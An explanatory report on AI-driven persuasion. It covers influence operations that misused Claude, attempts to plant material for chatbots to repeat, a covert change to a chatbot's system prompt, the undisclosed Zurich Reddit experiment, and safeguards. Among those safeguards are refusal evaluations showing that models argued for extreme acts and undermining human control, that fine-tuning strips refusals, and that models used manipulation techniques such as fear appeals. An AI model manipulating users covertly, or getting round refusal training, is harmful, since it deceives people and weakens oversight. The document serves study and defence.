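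The French agency's network slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, apparently according to who was paying. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, roughly 127 per site, but most drew little visible engagement. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material by radio, satellite and television. Those outlets already had audiences before their staff used Claude.

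Even for state media, the audience for the AI-written part is uncertain. When Anthropic matched Claude's output to published items, the matches ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went out on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

A one-category difference on the Breakout Scale means little. The Bangladeshi operation got a 3 because similar videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The exiled opposition group got a 2 despite having satellite television and shortwave radio.

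View counts can also be fake. The figures showing millions of views for one Malaysian official came from the Turkish company's own software. In another request, the operator wanted a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

Some operations targeted a few powerful people instead of the public. The operator tied to the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and made sure neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Changing one diplomat's position with such a speech would matter more than thousands of online views, but the Breakout Scale would probably not capture that effect.

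Investigators outside the AI companies have reached similar conclusions about how many people these operations reach. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the social network analysis company Graphika, finds that AI-enabled operations have produced large amounts of low-quality content, but engagement figures show that they still reach few real people.

### Texting voters and impersonating friends

A chatbot can also contact people directly. Political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the debater and canvasser experiments covered earlier. Volunteers already use texting platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters, and the paper cites reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI for some of these conversations.

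A campaign that uses AI openly is not running an influence operation, because voters know who is contacting them and why. The campaign becomes deceptive if it presents the AI as a local volunteer or hides which campaign is contacting voters.

Texting voters probably achieves much less than the conversations in those experiments, because voters can ignore a text and because AI's lead over skilled people depended on long, fast replies. AI's main advantage for a campaign may be that it can answer thousands of people at once for little money.

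In a documented case of covert conversation, the exiled Iranian group's operators had Claude imitate a real activist's writing and chat with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. The impersonating accounts also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 people. These people had reason to trust the activist, so impersonation could make a message more persuasive than the experiments between strangers suggest, but nobody knows whether it did here.

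### Planting material for chatbots to repeat

Propaganda can also reach people through chatbots. Chatbots learn from web pages during training, and many search the web before answering, so a false article that almost no one reads could still affect what a chatbot tells its users. The French agency designed its articles to rank highly in search engines, which might also make a chatbot more likely to find them. Anthropic does not report that any chatbot repeated them.

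The best-known suspected attempt to influence what chatbots say is by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles but have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and about a third of the answers repeated the claims. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, an audit of four chatbots, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites.

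The results depend heavily on the questions asked. A chatbot is more likely to cite a propaganda site when almost nobody else has written about the subject, and Alyukov and colleagues explain most of the references they found this way. If they are right, the network may not have manipulated the models, which may have cited its articles only because little else was available. Both audits tested 2025 chatbots and found that they sometimes repeat such material. Neither measured whether users believed the false answers, so the audits don't show that planting such material changes public opinion.

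### Changes made inside the company

A chatbot's owner or staff can change its instructions, so they do not need to plant anything. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up a baseless conspiracy theory about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. Velez and colleagues mention baseball and sinus treatments as examples. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt.

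Whoever changed Grok's prompt immediately reached people who were already using it. Having to attract an audience limited most of the other cases. The French agency, for example, had to create about 70 websites and hope that readers would come.

Nobody measured whether Grok's replies changed anyone's mind. The replies were so out of place that users quickly noticed and complained, which probably made the claims less persuasive. A subtler slant in answers to political questions would be harder to spot, and outsiders might never learn of it.

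### Faking a consensus

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (*Science*, January 2026), forecasts more advanced operations. A "swarm" is a large group of AI-run accounts that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal and adjust to how people respond. They could join real online communities and write in different voices, so they would not look like copies of one another.

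Fake accounts can make a view seem common or respectable, even if no single post is convincing, because readers take them for many independent people. Suppose 40 real people comment on a proposal and are evenly split. Adding ten fake accounts that support it raises visible support from 50% (20 of 40) to 60% (30 of 50). If opponents then keep quiet because they think they are in the minority, the gap grows without more fake posts.

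Operators have already built some parts of this, while others remain forecasts.

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| One operation runs hundreds of fake accounts | Observed in the operations aimed at Malaysia and tied to the Emirates |
| AI agents work from shared instructions and long-term memory | Observed in the exiled Iranian group's operation |
| AI talks with real people who do not know what it is | Observed in the same operation, and in an undisclosed experiment on Reddit |
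| Large numbers of accounts coordinate and adapt with little human direction | Forecast |
| People mistake the accounts for a majority and change their views | Forecast |

People still made the main decisions in the operations in the table of Claude cases. A committee approved the exiled group's material, and the Kenyan operator chose the political messages before asking Claude to write posts. Many fakes were also easy to link to one another. For example, the French agency's sites published almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

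More capable models could remove these signs, as Schroeder and colleagues expect. Fake accounts also need readers to make a view look popular. Swarms might partly avoid this distribution problem, because an account that replies in a busy forum does not need followers of its own. But it would have to earn other users' trust, and moderators who found one fake account might trace the rest.

### The cases nobody reports

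Companies report only the cases they detect and choose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, so they are not a random sample of misuse. It also stopped some operations before they could build an audience. This may partly explain their low reach, which therefore does not prove that they would have failed if left alone.

Each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can see material as Claude produces it but must rely on public sources and other companies to learn what happened afterwards. It opened its investigation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers, and found the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different models at different stages. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*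 (2026) gives an example of this partial view. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement discredit Japan's prime minister, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of operations. AI companies have no such records of someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

The most successful operations may be the hardest to find, because an opinion spread by a hidden operation looks like any other. This is a reason to treat the low ratings with caution, but not evidence of a large hidden effect. Journalists and rival governments have more chances to notice operations that reach millions of people, and most political messages change few minds even when people see them.

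Views and likes cannot show whether an operation changed opinions, since people who already agree are more likely to click. One way to find out would be to compare opinions just inside and just outside the range of Radio Lengo Songo, the station that the Russian operator in the Central African Republic used. That might reveal the station's effect, but not how much AI added to it, because the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, set up the station in 2017, years before Claude existed.

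## When does research on persuasion become a risk itself?

Research on persuasion can harm the people it studies, for instance by deceiving them without their agreement. It can also help would-be manipulators by showing them what works or giving them tools. These two dangers need different precautions because a study can pose either one without the other.

### The Zurich experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that convince them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone, though the forum's rules forbid AI-generated comments.

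*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's preliminary write-up, explains the method. The program assigned each post at random to one of three versions. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalised version, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third version used a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, to match the forum's style. For each post, the program generated 16 possible replies, and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

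| Source of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| AI, forum style | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Forum users | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

Some of the accounts used identities that a model cannot have. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that, according to the moderators, these identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The write-up does not mention them. The false identities make the experiment manipulative, because a reader who gave weight to a survivor's experience was relying on something that never happened.

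### How the moderators, Reddit and the university reacted

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule on AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had also harmed the forum, since people may stop debating there if they suspect they are talking to bots. Some readers replied that online forums were already full of bots, so the trust was misplaced to begin with, but that does not mean the forum's users agreed to let researchers deceive them.

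Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, calls the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The write-up reports that forum users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, and quotes Lee saying that the company had detected many of them. The order of events is unclear, but a platform may detect AI accounts that its users don't notice.

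The university's position changed over a few days. According to the moderators, its ethics commission first replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher but had no power to stop publication. It considered the risks minimal and the findings important, so suppressing them would be disproportionate. The university then promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The write-up says the university's ethics committee approved the study, but Retraction Watch reported that the committee had made recommendations the researchers did not follow.

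### What the deception gained

The researchers justified working in secret by the need for realism. Earlier studies had mostly used paid participants who knew they were being observed, whereas people on r/ChangeMyView were debating for their own reasons. But the design could not support the most striking result, that AI replies earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The program randomised which version of the AI answered a post, not whether an AI or a person did. Forum users chose which posts to answer, and the AI submitted the best of 16 drafts.

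The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded those that were later missing from the forum. If people who kept their original opinion were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's measured success rates would be too high. A delta records only that a poster publicly credited a reply with changing some part of their view, not whether the change lasted.

In the more reliable randomised comparison between versions, profiling people from their posting history raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were of similar size, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so this could easily be chance. The researchers inferred people's ethnicity and politics without permission, for no detectable gain. The small difference is consistent with the small effect of personalisation in the much larger British study, where everyone had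 consented.

### Consent, deception and correction

Researchers can obtain informed consent without revealing everything in advance. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told The Washington Post (2025) that deception can be justified in research of high social value, but that consent has become central to research ethics because respect for people and their autonomy depends on it.

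Costello and colleagues also lied to people in their experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, and more systematically than the Zurich team did. They let their models invent evidence, but participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. The researchers admitted only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. They also asked participants to write social media posts without publishing them, so that false claims would not reach people outside the study.

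Everyone who had read the case for a theory had to confirm that they understood it probably contained false claims. They then had a corrective conversation, which left average belief below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, the team gave this conversation to everyone, including people whose chatbot had argued against the theory. On Reddit, by contrast, a person who had read a comment by the invented trauma counsellor could learn the truth only from the moderators' announcement or the news, and many people who read the replies without posting probably never did.

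Consent does not remove every risk from a long study. In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income (UBI), Velez and colleagues could view transcripts of participants' everyday conversations, and they built a system that alerted them to sensitive or unsafe exchanges. Their ethics statement mentions no debriefing. In a debriefing, researchers can tell participants that a chatbot was trying to influence them, but they cannot correct an opinion about UBI as they would a false claim.

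### Can covert persuasion be studied with consent?

The UBI experiment shows that a study can get participants' consent and still be realistic, at least inside a chatbot. Participants agreed that they might encounter persuasive information, but the researchers hid the chatbot's instruction to argue about UBI. The setup was realistic enough to show how rarely the subject came up, which a single assigned conversation could not have done.

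Researchers could measure how much the consent form's warning makes people wary by randomly varying the form. Some participants would read that they might encounter persuasive information, while others would read that the chatbot might argue for a position on economic policy without disclosing it. If the second group changed their views much less, the ordinary form would probably be reducing the chatbot's effect too.

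A public forum is harder because a reply reaches everyone who reads the discussion. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and pointed to earlier studies the forum had taken part in. They also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Such a test harms nobody on the forum, but it cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

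One reader at Retraction Watch suggested a compromise, based on the ethicist Sissela Bok's argument that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing its details. Researchers could ask a forum's members whether they would accept undisclosed AI replies sometime in the coming year, and tell them afterwards which replies were AI-generated. If members refused, the team could open its own forum with rules that allowed the experiment. Fewer people would post there, and they might differ from ordinary users. This would make the experiment less realistic, but it is hard to justify running it instead in a community that volunteers had built and whose rules forbade it.

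### What a study can release

Once a study is finished, its authors have to decide how much to make public. Each kind of material helps attackers and defenders differently.

| Material | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Shows which methods are worth trying | Warns the public and shows which risks are largest |
| Prompts | A tested set of instructions to copy | Allows exact replication and tests of other models |
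| Conversations with before-and-after ratings | Training data for a more persuasive system | Allows error checks and study of misleading tactics |
| Reward model | Picks the most persuasive of several drafts | Helps flag unusually persuasive replies |
| Trained weights | A ready-made persuader that no company can switch off | Allows direct tests of countermeasures |

Publishing a prompt saves an attacker little work because prompts are usually short and in plain English. Velez and colleagues printed their covert instruction in full. They had developed it in two days by replaying the openings of real conversations and counting how often the chatbot mentioned universal basic income (UBI). With the first draft, the chatbot mentioned UBI in 8 of 40 conversations when told to support it and 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. With the final version, it did so in 30% and 23% of 100 new conversations.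 The published prompt would save an imitator perhaps two days' work, and it gives anyone checking a chatbot for hidden persuasion a realistic example to test against.

Conversation data can save much more. The 56,283 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model took about 8,400 hours of participants' time at nine minutes each, which would cost about £100,000 at £12 an hour. A government could easily afford this, but one person running fake accounts probably could not. The conversations could therefore be more useful to a small operation than any description of the method.

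### What the main studies released

Hackenburg and colleagues published their aggregated data and analysis code but withheld the raw conversations. They cited participants' privacy, not the risk of misuse, but this also prevents imitators from using the conversations as training data. Their data statement does not mention the reward model or the trained weights. They could not have released the reward model's weights because it was a version of OpenAI's closed GPT-4o.

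Costello and colleagues were more open about their conspiracy experiments. They put all the conversations from their first experiment on a public website and included the prompts in their supplementary material, so anyone can read the evidence a model invented for a conspiracy theory. This adds little to the danger, because several commercial models would write similar material on request. The researchers do not discuss releasing the safeguard-free version of GPT-4o, which is also a closed model.

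Participants in the 2024 debunking study agreed to let researchers share their data once identifying details were removed. The corrected archive leaves out free text, locations and exact times, and replaces participants' identifiers with new codes. It still includes a warning that unusual combinations of answers could identify someone, so protecting privacy limits what researchers can share even when a study's purpose is benign.

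### Openness and restraint

The errors in that 2024 study are good evidence for sharing data and code. A reader could not have found the extra rows or the misapplied screening rules from the published averages alone. Aggregated data might have hidden them too, since screening happens before anyone calculates an average. But checking for such errors requires only participants' ratings and the analysis code, not a persuasive model, so the case for open data does not extend to releasing model weights.

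Supporters of openness also argue that people need to know what these systems can do. The Zurich researchers gave this reason for publishing, and in their write-up they urged platforms to develop ways of detecting AI-generated manipulation. Opponents can reply that publishing the findings is enough to warn people. The need to build defences is a stronger reason to share more than the findings, because a company cannot easily test a filter against a persuasion system it has never seen. Giving vetted researchers access would meet much of that need without putting the material online.

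The best argument for restraint is that others can easily copy the work, and nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could add a reward model to a small open model to get around the safeguards on commercial ones. They also think a reward model could do better than theirs, which chose only among replies written under the same instruction.

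However, the reward model added little to commercial models, which were already more persuasive, and it would not have helped an influence operation find an audience. These limits are a good reason not to suppress findings or ordinary prompts, but a weaker reason to release a model trained to persuade, since defenders could get most of the benefit through restricted access.

The moderators feared that publishing the Zurich results would encourage more experiments of the same kind, according to The Decoder. Publishing would reward the researchers for breaking the rules, but withholding the data would waste information that people had already been deceived to provide. The decision not to publish did little to stop the main claim from spreading, which was that AI is several times as persuasive as forum users. The team closed public access to its write-up, but Retraction Watch had saved a copy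 and linked to that instead. Nobody outside the team can check the data behind the claim.

### Rules since 2025

The most direct change came from the University of Zurich, where the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences intends to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin, according to Retraction Watch. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research also condemn the experiment as unethical. Both responses concern how researchers treat the people they study.

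Ethics boards are poorly placed to deal with misuse of a study's results. Under US federal rules, they should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying the findings as risks of the research. University boards in the United States judged the conspiracy and UBI experiments exempt from the rules' full requirements, a decision that depends mainly on the risk to participants. A board could therefore approve a study with careful consent and debriefing without considering whether the researchers should publish a model trained to persuade. The decision to publish falls largely to the researchers, their funders and the journals.

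## What safeguards exist, and do they work?

Safeguards against AI persuasion can target the model or the user, or work through developer policies, laws and platform rules. How well each works depends on who is doing the persuading. Outsiders may use a commercial chatbot, as the operators caught by OpenAI and Anthropic did, or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can watch them or cut them off. The company that owns a chatbot may also slant its answers.

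### Will a model agree to persuade?

Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, and outsiders can test whether the training worked. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). It measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds, because researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot could talk real people into joining a terrorist group.

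The model under test is told to persuade a user to accept a statement. A second model plays the user, who strongly disagrees. They exchange messages for three rounds, and a third model judges whether each of the persuader's messages was an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements fall into six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample that included hard cases. A simulated user is less of a problem here than in studies of opinion change, because the test scores only what the persuader writes.

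In 2025 tests by Kowal and colleagues, GPT-4o argued for 59 of 100 statements that promoted acts such as torture and human trafficking. It refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safety training apparently covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to encourage one.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever argued for the extreme statements, so developers can train models not to do this. Gemini 3 Pro argued for them about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and 25% when set to reason at length, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have since replaced all these models, and the results are a poor guide to how their successors behave.

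Refusing to promote torture also offers little protection against political manipulation. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, although GPT-5.2 resisted far more often in the conspiracy experiments covered earlier. On ordinary political subjects, refusal would not be desirable, because a campaign can legitimately ask for an argument for a tax cut. The same text becomes deceptive when 300 fake accounts post it, but the model usually has no information about how its text will be used.

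Refusals are also easy to avoid. In a small course project, Begmuratov tested four open-weight models on 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and the models argued for 85 to 100% of them. Someone with access to a developer's fine-tuning service can remove even a closed model's refusals, as Kowal and colleagues showed with GPT-4o in 2025. People who run an open-weight model can retrain it without getting past any company's checks.

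### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Google DeepMind's study of manipulation, published in March 2026, measured effects on people. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with participants in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. A control group read one-sided information cards, while everyone else talked with the model, which had a hidden goal.

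The table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed with the position argued by the model or cards changed sides. The percentages come from the study's participant counts.

| Subject | Participants in all | Information cards | Hidden goal, told not to deceive | Hidden goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 3,603 | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 3,309 | 35% | 62% | 65% |
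| Health | 3,189 | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity, how often it uses manipulative techniques, from its efficacy, how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. They measured propensity only in the policy conversations, where another model looked for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The tested model used at least one technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not told to. Yet the difference in the share of people who changed sides, 49% against 46%, could easily be due to chance.

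Training these techniques out of a model would make it more respectful of people's reasoning, but might not make it much less persuasive. People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged another group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40% of people in the AI groups agreed to sign a petition on the policy, compared with 34% of those who read the cards, but donations did not reliably differ. In the finance task, 60 to 62% staked part of a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% in the control group. The health conversations had no reliable effect on behaviour.

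Results from one subject or country may not apply to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The low figures for health aren't evidence that health advice is safe from manipulation, because they may partly reflect stronger cards, which were written as reviews by other users.

A weak test can also falsely reassure developers. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than earlier models but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of people changing sides had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study was too small to tell whether that increase was real, so it could not rule out that the newer model was more effective.

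### What developers have promised

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and what protection a model needs before release. The first version tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas, not including persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

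The case for this change is reasonable, because most influence operations have failed to find an audience and investigators can see what an operation does, which testers cannot see before release. But investigations start after the misuse has begun, and they do not cover a slant that OpenAI itself introduces. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the same update for dropping a requirement to test fine-tuned models. That matters here because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

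OpenAI has since returned to the subject to meet legal requirements in the European Union and California. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in 2026, includes harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the company was still using it in August 2026, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That month, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, recorded only a new featured article on the governance framework's web page. On this evidence, OpenAI was assessing manipulation for legal purposes going into late 2026 but had not restored persuasion to its own list of tracked risks.

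In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a level at which a model could contribute to severe harm without extra protection. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) still calls this level "exploratory".

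Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is the newest version found and keeps the category. Google tests a new frontier model before its first public release. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must judge that its protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In doing so, it may consider rival models, and if they are as capable and poorly protected, it can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning is logical for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, also objects that the process relies on Google's own judgement with little external accountability.

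These policies did not predict how the companies' models behaved. GPT-5.1, released after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list, almost never promoted extreme acts, while Gemini 3 Pro, released after Google had added manipulation, usually did. One explanation is that Google's threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas the APE test measures what it will do when asked. Under such a threshold, a company can release a model that will argue for almost anything if it judges the model not persuasive enough to be dangerous.

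### Labels, warnings and lessons for users

Telling people that a message comes from AI does little to reduce its influence. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which labels did not reliably make a message less influential. Similarly, in the experiments on election candidates, many participants changed their views even though they knew that an AI would try to persuade them. In the health-assistant experiment described by McVerry, a small icon warning of possible errors was not enough either.

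Warnings that a chatbot may have been prompted to persuade work better. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed housing or one of 15 other political subjects with a chatbot that usually argued against their view. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Their views changed 48% less than the control group's (confidence interval 37 to 60%). Telling people in addition which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

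The control group's answers moved by about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, but some of that was probably the drift back from extreme answers that happens without persuasion. The warning may therefore have removed more than half of the real effect. But participants could guess from a paragraph about manipulation what the researchers expected, so a demand effect may have exaggerated the warning's benefit. Everyone read the warning just before the conversation, and people might stop noticing one that appeared every day.

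Fan and colleagues tried a longer lesson in a study of 274 people. One group played the part of a language model in training, choosing the next word and then the better of two answers, while a control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels. The lesson led to 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If half the control group had said yes, about 37% of the lesson group would have done so. The confidence interval only narrowly excludes no effect, and none of the tasks was political.

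### Do warnings also weaken accurate persuasion?

A warning that makes people resist every chatbot would also make their false beliefs harder to correct. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts always pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists and to stay truthful.

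| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception, on a 0 to 4 scale |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT's training data lean towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus its chief executive's ties to the other party | 0.86 |

The strongest warning weakened the correction by 28% (confidence interval 16 to 40%). It also cut the share of people who completely gave up the misconception from 34% to 22%. Participants who read it wrote and argued more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it. A fourth group read an even-handed warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, which had no detectable effect.

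That null result seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's result, since both warnings were general, but the wording may explain the difference. The even-handed message described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand's warning said that a chatbot may be trying to manipulate the reader. People may be more forgiving of accidental bias than of deliberate manipulation. The topics also differed, so only an experiment testing both messages on the same topic could settle this.

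Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which is mildly encouraging. But they did not test the warning on accurate corrections, and someone who trusts AI in general may still resist what it says in a particular conversation. If the warning halved every effect, a debunking conversation that lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by 8 points would lower it by only 4. In Fan and colleagues' study, people who took the lesson were also somewhat less likely to give to a real charity, though that difference was not reliable on its own.

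A better lesson would teach people to tell good evidence from bad. A button for checking answers, like the one in the health-assistant experiment, may help, because checking can support true claims as well as expose false ones. The button protects people less against true facts chosen to mislead.

### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI for subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans using AI to exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

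The ban applies only if the technique causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". Akbulut and colleagues point out that their own study could not ethically reproduce this condition. They also note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The Act counts harm to groups, but a regulator would have to prove it. In the eight-week experiment, the instruction about universal basic income was covert, but a shift of one percentage point in support for a policy would be hard to present as significant harm to anyone. It would be even harder to prosecute a one-sided but accurate answer.

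The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories agree to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation, before anyone has proved harm. The code can require a company to look for these risks, as OpenAI's governance framework illustrates, but the company does much of the assessment itself.

These duties apply only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that became about as persuasive as GPT-4o with the help of a reward model, probably took less than a tenth of that. The ban on manipulation still applies to someone who downloads such a model for a propaganda campaign, but regulators would have to find that person before they could enforce it.

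### Election rules and account checks

Election rules on AI mostly concern disclosure. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity. In 2024, US regulators confirmed that limits on automated phone calls cover AI-generated voices, shortly after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay home. EU rules that took effect in October 2025 require paid political advertisements to identify their sponsor.

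Authorities can enforce AI disclosure rules against campaigns they can locate and fine. A campaign that passed off a chatbot as a local volunteer would be taking a legal risk in California, but foreign operators seldom face that risk. Most of these rules also don't cover a chatbot's answer to a voter's own question, because the voter knows it comes from AI and nobody has paid for it as an advertisement. Even full compliance might have little effect on what voters believe, because labels do little to make messages less persuasive.

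Account verification makes social media users prove who they are, for example with a phone number or an identity document. This makes large networks of fake accounts more expensive, although it cannot detect AI-written text. The Turkish company would have needed 1,000 convincing identities for its 1,000 fake accounts, or people willing to rent out theirs. Verification would not have affected the Iranian operators, whose invented journalists published through existing news outlets. It also endangers people with good reasons for anonymity, such as critics of an authoritarian government. Platforms can look for suspicious behaviour instead, though Reddit caught only some of the accounts in the Zurich experiment.

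### Auditing a chatbot's answers

Auditors can ask a chatbot many questions and look for a pattern. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment mentioned universal basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). But an ordinary chatbot may also mention the policy, so the auditor would need something to compare it with. The researchers could compare their chatbot with an unmodified version, while an outside auditor would have to use rival chatbots or the same chatbot's earlier answers.

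A slant in answers to political questions is easier to test for. Auditors can ask the same question about two candidates, or about the arguments for and against a ballot measure, and compare the replies. The result depends on which questions they choose, as it did in the audits of Russian propaganda. Chatbots also adapt to their users, so an audit run from a new account may miss what a committed Republican or a long-standing customer sees. Real users could donate their conversations to auditors, but they would give up some privacy.

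Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, which would make it easier to regulate. But if a chatbot slants its answers to people who ask how to vote, each answer can look reasonable and the bias may appear only in a large sample. An audit also cannot establish whether a slant was deliberate. Investigators would need system prompts, training records and internal messages to determine that.

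### Three actors, different weak points

| Safeguard | Outsider using a commercial chatbot | Operator of an open-weight model | Company that owns the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops some extreme requests, few ordinary political ones | Operator can retrain the model or choose another | Company decides what the model refuses |
| Developer's monitoring | Can close accounts, often after the material is out | None | Company would be policing itself |
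| Warnings and lessons | Help only people who know they are dealing with AI | Same | Help if someone else provides them |
| EU ban on manipulation | Hard to enforce against hidden or foreign operators | Same | Enforceable, with proof of significant harm |
| Election disclosure rules | Work on campaigns that authorities can identify | Same | Rarely cover answers to users' questions |
| Account verification | Makes fake accounts more expensive | Same | None |
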